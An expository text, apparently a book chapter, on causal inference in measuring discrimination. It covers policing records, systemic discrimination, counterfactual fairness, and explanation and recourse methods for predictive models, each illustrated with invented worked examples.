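Race also differs from colour because a crimson square must be red, whereas a person's school or neighbourhood does not determine their race. A Black student can attend a mostly white school and remain Black. A researcher can therefore hold one constituent of race fixed while changing race through the others, though she cannot hold them all fixed. Mossé and colleagues use this to explain the example of the skirts. An experimenter may believe that dress is part of gender and still put both candidates in skirts, because she wants to know how employers treat men who break the dress code. She is then comparing two particular groups and should name them when she reports the result.

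In the wage example, an analyst who thinks that the segment is an effect of race can report $2 as the part of race's effect that does not run through the segment. An analyst who thinks that the segment is part of race will compute the same $2, but she will interpret it as the gap between Black and white workers in the same segment and take the effect of race to be $6. The analysts cannot tell from the wage data which of them is right.

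Kohler-Hausmann and Hu could answer that both analysts are still asking about individual workers, when discrimination concerns the social arrangement that makes race matter. Mossé and colleagues think that a causal model can also express questions about that arrangement. They give the example of Oona, a child whose parents forbid her to watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or whether she could watch it as a child if society had different norms about childhood. The second question keeps her a child but changes what being a child consists of. The corresponding question about wages is what Black workers would earn if being Black no longer affected which segment people worked in. Answering it would require equations for a labour market that nobody has observed.

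## Measuring discrimination: how the answer depends on what is held fixed

In the wage example, the size of the direct effect depended on whether the analyst compared workers within segments of the labour market or across all of them. Researchers who study the police often have no such choice, because police records cover only the people whom officers stopped. If officers discriminate in deciding whom to stop, that discrimination has already affected who appears in the records.

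### Force per stop and force per civilian

Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians, and the two groups behave identically. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious and 100 are doing something minor. The officers stop everyone whose conduct is serious, but only the Black civilians whose conduct is minor.

| | White civilians | Black civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
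| Stops for serious conduct | 100 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 20 | 24 |
| Stops for minor conduct | 0 | 100 |
| Force used in those stops | 0 | 4 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 14% |
| Force per civilian | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A Black civilian whom officers see is 40% more likely to experience force than a white one, but a researcher who has only the stop records would conclude that officers treat Black civilians more leniently. Stops for minor conduct seldom end in force, so each additional one lowers the rate of force per stop. If the officers stopped another 200 Black civilians for minor conduct and used force on 8 of them, the rate per stop would fall to 9%, while the rate per civilian seen would rise to 3.6%.

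If the 1,000 Black civilians had been white, officers would have used force on 20 of them instead of 28. Four of the eight extra cases come from harsher treatment of the same serious conduct, and four come from stops that officers would not have made of white civilians. If the records describe people's conduct, the researcher can measure the harsher treatment by comparing Black and white civilians stopped for serious conduct. She can't measure the effect of the extra stops this way, because the records contain no white civilians stopped for minor conduct.

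### Correcting the stop records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, worked out how large this error is. Their unit of study is the encounter, meaning any sighting of a civilian by the police. They imagine replacing the civilian with someone of another race who is in the same place and doing the same thing, which avoids having to define what it would mean to change one person's race.

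Let ρ be the share of stops of Black civilians that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In those stops, a white civilian would have walked on and experienced no force. The ordinary comparison wrongly assigns that white civilian the force rate of white people whom officers did stop. Correcting this gives

Effect among stopped Black civilians = gap in force per stop + ρ × force rate among stopped white civilians

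In the invented example, the gap is 14 − 20 = −6 percentage points and ρ is one half, so the effect is −6 + 0.5 × 20 = 4 points. That is 8 extra uses of force in 200 stops, which matches the earlier count. If ρ were 30%, the effect would be zero. Stop records alone can't determine the effect, because they are consistent with any value of ρ below 100%.

The correction also relies on four assumptions. Officers must record every stop in which they use force. They must never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a Black one pass. Force must be at least as likely in the stops they would make regardless of race as in the discriminatory ones. Officers must also encounter Black and white civilians in situations that are comparable after adjustment for the recorded circumstances. I find the last assumption the hardest to accept, but Knox and colleagues note that every study that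 estimates discrimination from such records needs it.

They applied the method to about five million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed in 2019. They took ρ from earlier research. One study, which compared stops with previous arrests, implied that 32% of stops of Black civilians were discriminatory. Another found that stops of Black civilians turned up evidence of the suspected crime less often than stops of white civilians in similar situations, which implied a share of at least 34%.

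| Black and Hispanic civilians, 2003–2013 | Assuming no discrimination in stops | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handcuffed because of their race | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Physically handled because of their race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Share of uses of force that were discriminatory | 10% | 39% |

Knox and colleagues later corrected two mistakes, neither of which affects the overall conclusion. An *Erratum* (2020) changed the lower limit for Hispanic civilians whom officers pushed against a wall from 26 to 22 per 1,000 encounters. A *Corrigendum* (2026) reported that the table of results for Black civilians had used 35% for ρ instead of 32%. The direction of the adjustment that uses ρ seems to me much more secure than its size, because both estimates of ρ come from the same police department's records and each depends on its own assumptions about how Black and white suspects differ.

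Researchers would do better to count the encounters that don't lead to stops as well. Knox and colleagues suggest doing this for traffic, where highway cameras can photograph every passing car and researchers can match the licence plates to police records. They could then calculate force per motorist, as in the last row of the invented table.

### The missing denominator

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, found a way to do without the total number of encounters. They ask how many times more likely a Black civilian is to experience force than a white one, which requires only the racial mix of the encounters:

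Risk ratio = ratio of force per stop × (odds that a stopped civilian is Black ÷ odds that an encountered civilian is Black)

In the invented example, the ratio of force per stop is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. Officers stop two Black civilians for each white one but see equal numbers of both, so the correction factor is 2. The risk ratio is therefore 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, the same as 2.8 ÷ 2.0.

For New York, the ratio of force per stop was 1.29. After the correction, it was 13.6 when Zhao and colleagues estimated the racial mix of encounters from a population survey of the metropolitan area, and 32.3 when they used a national survey about contact with the police. Neither survey counts the people officers see. If the odds of encountering a Black civilian were twice what the population survey implies, the ratio of 13.6 would fall to 6.8. Knox and colleagues distrust population figures for this purpose because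 police often stop people far from where they live. The census recorded only 25 residents in the precinct that covers Central Park. Zhao and colleagues call their data crude approximations and say they may have overestimated the effect because they had no information on how the civilians behaved or looked. They doubt that this could account for such large ratios.

They also warn against using the effect among recorded stops as a guide to the effect on everyone. In a hypothetical example, officers have 1,000 encounters, 900 with white civilians and 100 with Black civilians. In 30% of encounters they would stop the civilian only if the civilian were Black, in 20% only if the civilian were white, and in the other half they would stop nobody. Officers use force in 12% of stops of Black civilians and 10% of stops of white civilians. Black civilians are therefore more likely to be stopped and more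 likely to face force once stopped, and their risk of force per encounter is 3.6%, compared with 2.0% for white civilians. But the records contain 30 stops of Black civilians and 180 of white civilians, none of which would have happened if the civilian's race had been different. Being Black therefore adds about 4 uses of force in the first group and removes 18 in the second, so the average effect of being Black among recorded stops is a fall of about 7 percentage points in the risk of force.

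This reversal can happen only if officers sometimes stop white civilians in situations where they would let Black civilians pass, which Knox and colleagues assume never happens. They acknowledge exceptions, such as when officers suspect a white person of visiting a mostly Black neighbourhood to buy drugs, but consider them rare. A researcher who doubts that they are rare cannot rely on the effect among stops as even a rough indication of the overall effect.

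### When a second person decides

Most people in the criminal justice system face several decisions made by different officials. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes selection less of a problem than it seems. They extend Greiner and Rubin's idea of treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the feature that is changed. Their example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to charge the suspect. The arrest may depend on the officer's perception of the suspect's race, but it comes before the prosecutor's perception, so a researcher studying the prosecutor's decision can hold the arrest fixed.

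The goal is to estimate how much changing only the race stated in the file would change the charging rate, on average, among people already arrested. Researchers can estimate this from ordinary records under two conditions. The first, which Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, those the prosecutor perceives as Black and those the prosecutor perceives as white would be equally likely to be charged if the prosecutor perceived them all as the same race. The second, overlap, is that files with each set of recorded characteristics exist for both races.

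They tested the idea in simulations in which officers discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports. When the analysis included everything the prosecutor read, the estimates centred on the true amount of discrimination in charging, however biased the arrests were. When it omitted the officer's report, the estimates were too low. A falsified report doesn't invalidate the method, because the method measures only what the prosecutor does with the file.

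The team then examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black suspects and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment for the alleged offence, criminal history and other recorded facts, the estimated effect of being Black on the chance of a charge was −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 0.2). The records lacked some information that prosecutors had, such as forensic evidence. An omitted factor as influential as all the recorded facts combined, except the alleged offence, could raise the estimate above 13 points, though Gaebler and colleagues regard this as an extreme case.

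The study does not conclude that the system treats people equally. Prosecutors charged 46% of drug possession cases, at nearly the same rate for both races, but 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Even if a prosecutor treats identical files the same way, the charging decisions pass on any inequality that shaped the files.

This argument works better for research on charging than for research on force. Gaebler and colleagues concede that police use of force is a hard case, because the same officer usually decides on both the stop and the force, and it is difficult to imagine changing a civilian's race between the two decisions. Overlap also fails in the invented table, where a researcher can compare the 24% and 20% for serious conduct but has no white stops to compare with the 100 stops for minor conduct. *Causal inference and racial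 bias in policing* (2024), a later study of New York, reports how far its estimates change when such assumptions fail.

Gaebler and colleagues also point out that a total effect has to be measured from some starting point. The 2.8% and 2.0% in the invented table are rates per civilian officers see. Suppose that the Black and white populations are equally large, but the department sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods, so that officers see 2,000 Black civilians for every 1,000 white ones. Then they use force on 56 Black residents for every 20 white ones. The comparison per civilian seen leaves out the effect of the extra patrols because it holds patrols fixed, just as the comparison per stop holds stops fixed. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out decisions about where to deploy officers.

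### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Economists usually measure discrimination the way the résumé experiment does. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, call this kind direct discrimination. They define systemic discrimination as the part of a disparity that arises because discrimination in other decisions has affected what the evaluator sees.

To state this exactly, let A(g, S) be the average treatment that a person of group g receives with an application S. Let S(w) stand for the applications that white people typically have, and S(b) for those that Black people typically have, among people who started with the same qualifications. Then

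Total discrimination = A(w, S(w)) − A(b, S(b))

Direct discrimination = A(w, S(w)) − A(b, S(w))

Systemic discrimination = A(b, S(w)) − A(b, S(b))

The direct part is the effect of changing the group while the application stays the same, and the systemic part is the effect of changing the application to what it would typically have been for the other group, with the group itself held fixed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that equally able people apply for a first job and later for a better one:

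| | Got the first job | Callbacks for the better job, with experience | Callbacks, without experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White applicants | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Black applicants | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Overall, 32% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants get a callback for the better job, so total discrimination is 14 percentage points. If Black applicants had the same experience as white ones, 26% would get a callback. Direct discrimination is therefore 32 − 26 = 6 points and systemic discrimination is 26 − 18 = 8 points. A researcher who sent out only experienced résumés would find no discrimination.

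The split between the direct and systemic parts depends on the order of the changes, as it did for natural effects. If we measure the direct part using the experience Black applicants actually have, it is 8 points and the systemic part is 6. The total is 14 points either way.

Bohren and colleagues measure the systemic part with an iterated audit, an experiment that extends the usual audit design to a series of decisions. In the example, one audit would supply the 40% and 20% and a second the callback rates. In their first field experiment, racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring for the two reasons built into this example. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to gain experience, and experience was very valuable later. The second experiment showed how differences in the language of recommendation letters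 for men and women can lead to systemic discrimination in hiring for science and engineering. An employer who gives every letter the same weight may not discriminate directly, but still passes on the letter writers' bias.

The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) considers it an important contribution that the systemic part can include discrimination earlier in life or in other areas of society. The measure then depends on when the analyst compares people's qualifications. Suppose that a first job teaches skills as well as looking good on a résumé. If the analyst compares people who were equally able when they left school, the total is 14 points. If she compares people who are equally skilled when they apply for the better job, most of the 8 systemic points disappear, because the lost experience then counts as a difference in qualifications.

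The problem is worse without an experiment. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity* (2024) applies the same split to earnings and estimates that direct discrimination costs Black workers $2,230 a year and total discrimination $3,740, which leaves about $1,500 as systemic. The total measures discrimination only among people with equal initial qualifications, which the paper describes as unobservable. Treating the whole $3,740 as discrimination therefore requires assuming that Black and white workers started with equal qualifications, or that discrimination caused any initial difference.

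### Explaining a gap without changing anyone's group

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, avoid the question of what it would mean to change a person's group. They start from the observed gap between two groups and ask how a treatment, such as going to college, contributes to it. The only thing they imagine changing is the treatment. The average outcome in each group has three parts:

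Average outcome = average without the treatment + share treated × average effect + extra gain from selection

The last part is the covariance between getting the treatment and benefiting from it. It is positive if the people who get the treatment are the ones who gain most, and zero if the treatment is assigned at random. Earlier methods had overlooked it, and Yu and Elwert regard isolating it as their main contribution.

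Suppose that everyone in two groups would earn $15 an hour without college. In each group, college would raise pay by $10 an hour for half the people and by nothing for the other half, and half the people attend. In group A, the people who attend are exactly those who benefit, so average pay is $20. In group B, attendance is unrelated to benefit, so average pay is $17.50. Group B averages $2.50 less even though both groups would earn the same without college, attend at the same rate and have the same average benefit from college. Equalising attendance rates would therefore not help group B, but better advice about who should attend might.

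This method suits a policymaker who wants to know which change would narrow a gap, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap is discrimination. Group B may get worse advice because its schools have fewer counsellors, and a difference in pay without college may also have unjust causes. To estimate the parts of the gap from observational data, researchers need to measure everything that affects both attendance and pay.

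### Predictions and the variables behind them

Companies that use statistical models to choose applicants also have to decide what to hold fixed. They still have to decide this if they delete race from the data, because other inputs may be effects of race.

Hu's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) describes Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at the mostly Black Pomona High School. We add to the example that the school's hostility to Black students lowers their grades by 0.2, and that a company interviews everyone with an average of at least 3.85. If we change Jamal's race and hold his grades fixed, he still gets no interview, because the company's rule doesn't use race. Race therefore has no direct effect on the decision. But if we let his grades change with his race, his average is 3.9 and he gets an interview.

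Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, would count this rule as unfair. They call a prediction counterfactually fair if, for each person, it would have had the same distribution of values had the protected attribute been different. They compute the counterfactual by abduction, action and prediction, so every variable that depends on the attribute can change. The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to base predictions only on things that are not effects of the attribute. The company could estimate the grades students would have had without the hostility, 3.9 for Jamal, and use those. It would need the right equation for grades, because underestimating the effect of the hostility by 0.1 would put Jamal at 3.8 and he would not get the interview.

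*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) uses the name "counterfactual fairness" for a different criterion. This criterion holds fixed every variable that directly affects the outcome of interest, other than the protected attributes. In the paper's recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender may change their given name but not their education, because education affects job performance. If grades also affect job performance, the company's rule passes this test, so the same rule can be counterfactually fair under one paper's definition and unfair under another's.

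Kusner and colleagues also noticed that a model could use the race of a person's mother and still count as fair under their definition, because a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not an effect of it. They replied that the fault lies in leaving the mother's race off the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the causes of anything already on it. A later defence, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), says that this rule was never a fundamental part of the definition, and argues that deciding which attributes to protect is a value judgement that people should not leave to an automatic procedure.

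### Letting only some paths respond

Counterfactual fairness may be too strict if some effects of an attribute are acceptable. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the standard example, a dispute over admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women more often applied to departments with low admission rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, whatever their sex. If 80% of men and 30% of women apply to the first, the university admits 52% of men and 32% of women. Neither department treats women and men differently, but many women would have applied to the first department, and had a better chance of admission, if they had been men.

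A path-specific criterion lets the analyst accept this effect while forbidding others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the following procedure:

1. Choose the set of paths from the attribute to the decision that should not matter.
2. Change the attribute, but carry the change forward only along those paths. Everything else keeps the value that goes with the person's actual attribute.
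3. Call the decision fair if it comes out the same, on average, among people who share the chosen characteristics.

The criterion can coincide with counterfactual fairness if the set of unfair paths contains every path, and it resembles the résumé experiment if the set contains only the direct arrow. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2018) applies the idea to predictive models by correcting the variables that the attribute affects along unfair paths. The correction removes the unfair part of each variable and keeps the rest, so an employer could still use Jamal's grades after removing the effect of the hostile school.

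In the first step, someone has to judge which paths are unfair. The survey says that the path through choice of department is not unfair, but one could disagree, because the university decides how many places each department has, and schools may have steered girls away from some subjects. We can't tell from the figures of 52% and 32% whether either of these makes the university responsible.

In American law, the disparate impact doctrine covers practices that harm one group more than another, even without any intention to discriminate. An employer may sometimes defend such a practice as a business necessity. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) notes that this defense may permit variables associated with a protected attribute if the employer can't do well enough without them. The paper proposes a way to calculate how much accuracy a model loses from blocking a given path. A court could use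 this figure, but would still have to decide how large a loss makes a practice necessary.

### Which white Greg?

Hu objects to the whole procedure. To compare Jamal with the person he would have been if he were white, whom she calls Greg, we have to describe Greg. She offers three versions, and the company's rule, with its invented threshold of 3.85, treats them differently:

| Version of Greg | Grade average | Interview? |
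| --- | --- | --- |
| Same school, same grades as Jamal | 3.70 | No |
| Same school, adjusted for the racial gap in grades there | 3.90 | Yes |
| Nearby mostly white school, adjusted for the national gap | 3.82 | No |

Each gap in grades is equally real, so we can't tell from the facts which adjustment is fair to Jamal. Hu doubts that anyone reasons about racial equality by choosing between school, state and national averages. She thinks we first judge that an outcome is unjust and then draw a causal diagram to fit. If the diagram's result matches our judgement, we say we chose the right paths, and if it doesn't, we change them. She therefore asks what the causal reasoning adds.

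Defenders of these methods can accept much of this. The 2024 defence of counterfactual fairness already treats the choice of protected attributes as a moral question, and the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) notes that path-specific methods require knowing the causal graph and separating its fair paths from its unfair ones.

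One reply to Hu's example is that the three Gregs correspond to different choices of path. The first reflects only the direct path, the second adds the effect of race on grades within a school, and the third adds its effect on which school a student attends. A second reply is that once someone has chosen the paths, the size of the adjustment is partly a factual matter. If the unfair path is the hostility at Pomona High School, the right correction is the effect of that hostility on grades. Neither a local nor a national gap measures that effect, because both include every other difference between Black and white students. These replies narrow Hu's problem but don't remove it, since someone still has to decide whether Jamal's attendance at Pomona is part of the injustice.

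The other reply is that revising the paths to fit our judgements is not empty if the same paths must then apply to other cases. An employer who corrects Jamal's grades for the school's hostility has to do the same for every Black student there, including those about whom she had no prior opinion. If she refuses, the diagram has helped to expose an inconsistency, and she has to give a reason.

Hu would rather start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure would produce. She mentions Stuyvesant High School, a selective public school in New York that admitted fewer than ten Black students, and thinks judgements about the purpose of elite public schools would quickly settle whether this is acceptable. She may be right about such an extreme case, but when the numbers are less extreme, her approach also needs a reference group. An official who wants the school to reflect "the population"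 must choose among the city's residents, its public school pupils and the children who sat the entrance test, and the Black share of these groups may differ as much as the grades of the three Gregs do.

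## Explaining a predictive model: which inputs should move when one is changed

Our verdict on the company's grade rule depended on whether we let Jamal's grades change along with his race. We face the same choice for each input when we explain a predictive model. We can ask how the prediction changes when only that input changes, or how it would change if the feature changed in the world and altered other inputs too.

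Suppose that the school predicts scores with its own equation, without the background term:

Predicted score = 10 + 4X + 2M + X·M

Suppose also that half of the students skip the course and do two projects, and the other half take it and do five. The model predicts 14 for students who skip the course and 29 for students who take it, so its average prediction is 21.5.

### Moving one input alone

A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows the average prediction at each value of one input. To draw it for the course, an analyst sets X to 0 for every student, leaves the recorded projects alone and averages the predictions. She then does the same with X set to 1:

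| | Students with two projects | Students with five projects | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course input set to 0 | 14 | 20 | 17 |
| Course input set to 1 | 20 | 29 | 24.5 |

On this reading the course is worth 7.5 points. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose letting the other inputs respond to the change. They add a causal model of the inputs, treat the predictor as one more equation in it, and run the three-step procedure for each student. The projects then change with the course, and the prediction rises from 14 to 29, so the course is worth 15 points.

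Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, in the sense that each person's mediator keeps its recorded value. For students who took the course, that value is M(1), not M(0), so the plot averages 6 and 9. Using only the records of students who skipped the course would give 6, the natural direct effect as defined earlier.

The effect of changing a feature can have opposite signs depending on whether the variables that depend on it change too or are held fixed. In one simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parental income P raises school funding, which equals 2P³ plus noise, and graduates' starting salary equals funding minus P² plus noise. Ignoring the noise, a rise in P from 0.5 to 1 increases funding by 1.75 and salary by 1. With funding held fixed, the same rise lowers salary by 0.75. When they trained a random forest (a model that averages many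 decision trees) on such data, its partial dependence plot rose with income, even though income's direct effect on salary is negative. This is probably because income and funding rise together in the data, so the forest used income partly as a stand-in for funding. The plot correctly described the forest but was a poor guide to income's direct effect in the world.

A total dependence plot requires a causal model, and the analyst may have the wrong one. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the plot under several candidate models and showing the range. If the school did not know whether the course leads to more projects, the range would run from 7.5 points (if it leads to none) to 15 (if it leads to three).

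### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

Analysts often want to explain a single prediction, for example why the model gives a particular student 29 when the average is 21.5. The most common method uses Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The analyst starts with all the inputs unknown, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the average prediction changes at each step. She repeats this for every order, and each input's share is the average change it produced. The shares add up to the gap between the student's prediction and the average, here 7.5 points.

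The difficulty is what to assume about inputs she has not yet revealed. There are three common answers:

- Marginal values draw them from the whole school, whatever she has revealed so far.
- Conditional values draw them from students who share the revealed inputs.
- Causal values draw them from the distribution they would have if someone had *set* the revealed inputs.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues introduced the causal version in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). For the student who took the course and did five projects, the marginal and causal calculations go as follows.

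1. Reveal the course first. The marginal method still treats the projects as equally likely to be two or five, so the average prediction is (20 + 29)/2 = 24.5. The course gets 3 points and the projects get the other 4.5. The causal method recognises that students on the course do five projects, so the prediction is already 29. The course gets all 7.5 points and the projects get nothing.
2. Reveal the projects first. Setting projects does not affect enrolment, so both methods average 20 and 29. The projects get 3 points and the course gets 4.5.
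3. Average the two orders.

| | Course, direct | Course, through projects | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Causal | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Causal, always revealing causes first | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

Conditional values also give 3.75 to each input, but for a different reason. Everyone with five projects is on the course, so either input can be inferred from the other, and whichever is added first gets all 7.5 points.

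Heskes and colleagues point out that marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects, because revealing one input never changes the distribution used for the others.

The method in the last row of the table suits chains of events in which people tend to credit the original cause. But the credit it assigns can depend heavily on an arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input gets a quarter of a point. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from one input to the other and always reveals causes first, the supposed cause gets nothing and its supposed effect gets half a point.

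*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes a similar change to integrated gradients, a method for models with smooth formulas. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up each one's contribution along the way. When the inputs go from no course and two projects to the course and five projects, the course and the projects each contribute 7.5 of the 15 points. *Causal Integrated Gradients* lets one input's path depend on another's. If the course accounts for all three extra projects, their 7.5 points become an indirect contribution of the course.

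### Is the explanation about the formula or the world?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the best case for changing one input alone. They distinguish a student's real features from the numbers entered into the computer. Taking the course leads a student to do more projects, but typing 1 for the course does not change the number typed for projects. The inputs are the only causes of the prediction, and anyone can set them separately. The marginal calculation is therefore the correct causal one for the model, and it requires no knowledge of how courses affect students.

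Conditional values can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model returns its first input and ignores its second, and in the data both inputs are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, conditional values give each input a quarter of a point, while marginal values give half a point to the first and none to the second. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses a forbidden input needs the marginal values.

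This example is a stronger objection to conditional values than to causal ones. If the two inputs are equal because of a third variable, setting the second would not change the first, so the causal method also gives the second input no credit. It gives the second input credit only if that input affects the first.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the methods on linear models, where marginal values came closer than conditional values to the correct contributions. They defined an input's correct contribution as its coefficient times its difference from its average, which counts only the input's direct effect. The test therefore shows that conditional values do not measure direct contributions, but not that people want direct contributions.

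Heskes and colleagues think people often want an explanation to include a feature's indirect effects. A genetic marker may strongly affect a diagnosis, but only through symptoms that the model uses, and marginal values would then give the marker almost no credit. Their main example is bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values treat season as a cause of the weather, so they give season credit and explain the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues say this fits how people think about causes, but they leave it to future user studies to confirm that practitioners find the explanations helpful.

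I think both sides are right about their own question. If the bike company wants to know why business falls in winter, it doesn't help to learn that its formula hardly uses the date. For an engineer looking for a bug in the formula, the link between winter and cold weather is irrelevant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, likewise recommends moving one input alone for debugging, and using conditional values to measure how well an input predicts in the observed data.

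Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested how the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the top features one at a time with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. Ranking by conditional values identified more of the 40 genes. The fitted model tended to keep only a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional values also gave credit to the others.

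The gene test does not show that conditional values identify causes, because a gene that only varies with one of the 40 also gets credit. The loan test changes the model's inputs one at a time, but a real applicant who raises her income may also raise her savings, and the test cannot show what the model would then predict.

### Combinations the model never saw

To compute partial dependence, the analyst used the model's prediction for a student on the course with two projects, but the school has no such student. The score equation gives 20 for this combination, which we know is correct only because we assumed the equation. A company usually learns its model from data, and the data may not determine the right prediction for such a combination. For example, two simpler rules also fit every student perfectly. One predicts 29 for anyone with at least four projects and 14 otherwise, and the other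 predicts 29 for anyone on the course and 14 otherwise.

| Model | No course, two projects | Course, five projects | Course, two projects | Course's partial dependence | Course's total dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score equation | 14 | 29 | 20 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Rule using projects only | 14 | 29 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Rule using the course only | 14 | 29 | 29 | 15 | 15 |

Total dependence is the same for all three models because it uses only combinations of inputs that occur in the school. Partial dependence differs, as it should, because the models differ. If the school began capping projects at two, students on the course would score 20, and both simple rules would be wrong. But the partial dependence of a fitted model can't show what the course does when projects stay fixed, because the data didn't constrain that part of the model.

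In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show that this problem affects many popular methods. One of them shuffles an input's values among the people in the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on ten inputs with known weights, and made two of the inputs strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three other inputs with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear models kept the correct ranking because they extend the same straight line beyond the data. The error therefore requires both dependent inputs and a flexible model, which is a common combination.

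Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the input and retraining the model, or shuffling the input only among cases with similar values of the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) develops restricted shuffling further. Its examples of the impossible data that unrestricted shuffling can create include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. It proves that, under an assumption about how the inputs vary together, data from restricted shuffling follow the same distribution as the original. However, restricted shuffling measures only what an input adds to the others. In the school, everyone with five projects is on the course, so shuffling the course among students with the same number of projects changes nothing. The course and the projects would both appear unimportant, although at least one of them matters.

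### Advice to a rejected applicant

When a bank's model rejects a loan, the applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. Researchers call this problem algorithmic recourse. A common approach, called a counterfactual explanation, is to show her the set of inputs closest to her own that the model would have approved. Despite its name, this approach uses no causal model, so it ignores how changing one input would affect the others.

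Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, explain the problem with an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000, and her total is $200,000. The explanation may suggest a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary, so that her balance is 0.3 times her salary plus $2,500. A raise of $10,000 then also adds $3,000 to her balance:

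| | Salary | Balance | Model's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Salary raised, balance held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Balance raised alone | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Salary raised, balance responds | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the total, one dollar directly and $1.50 through savings. The advised raise of $25,000 is therefore two and a half times what she needs. With that raise, her balance would be $32,500 and her total $262,500.

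Following the advice can also leave the prediction unchanged. In another of their examples, a farming team uses a model to choose a site for a rice field, and the air cools by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model adds three points for each extra 100 metres and three for each extra degree. A counterfactual explanation that holds temperature fixed could recommend moving 100 metres uphill. At the new site the field would gain three points for altitude and lose three for temperature, so the prediction would not change. The team could keep the temperature constant with a greenhouse, but the advice leaves out the cost of building one.

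Karimi and colleagues prove that advice of this kind generally works as stated only if the inputs a person acts on have no effects on the other inputs. Otherwise she has to hold those other inputs fixed by separate effort. Their remedy is to search over actions instead of over inputs:

1. For each possible action, use the three-step procedure to work out all the inputs the person would then have.
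2. Keep the actions after which the model would approve her.
3. Recommend the one that costs her least.

The search can also allow for inputs that a person can change only indirectly. People can't set their own credit score, but it may rise when they save more. Some actions also change an input without cutting it off from its causes. If the applicant borrows from relatives, her balance goes up by the amount she borrows, but she can still save 30% of her salary.

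One test of the method used a public dataset of German credit applicants and causal equations estimated from the data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as risky, ordinary advice was to wait six years. The new method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. This took 42% less effort, measured by the size of each change relative to that input's range. Across 50 rejected applicants, ordinary advice required on average 39% more effort under one type of model and 65% more under another.

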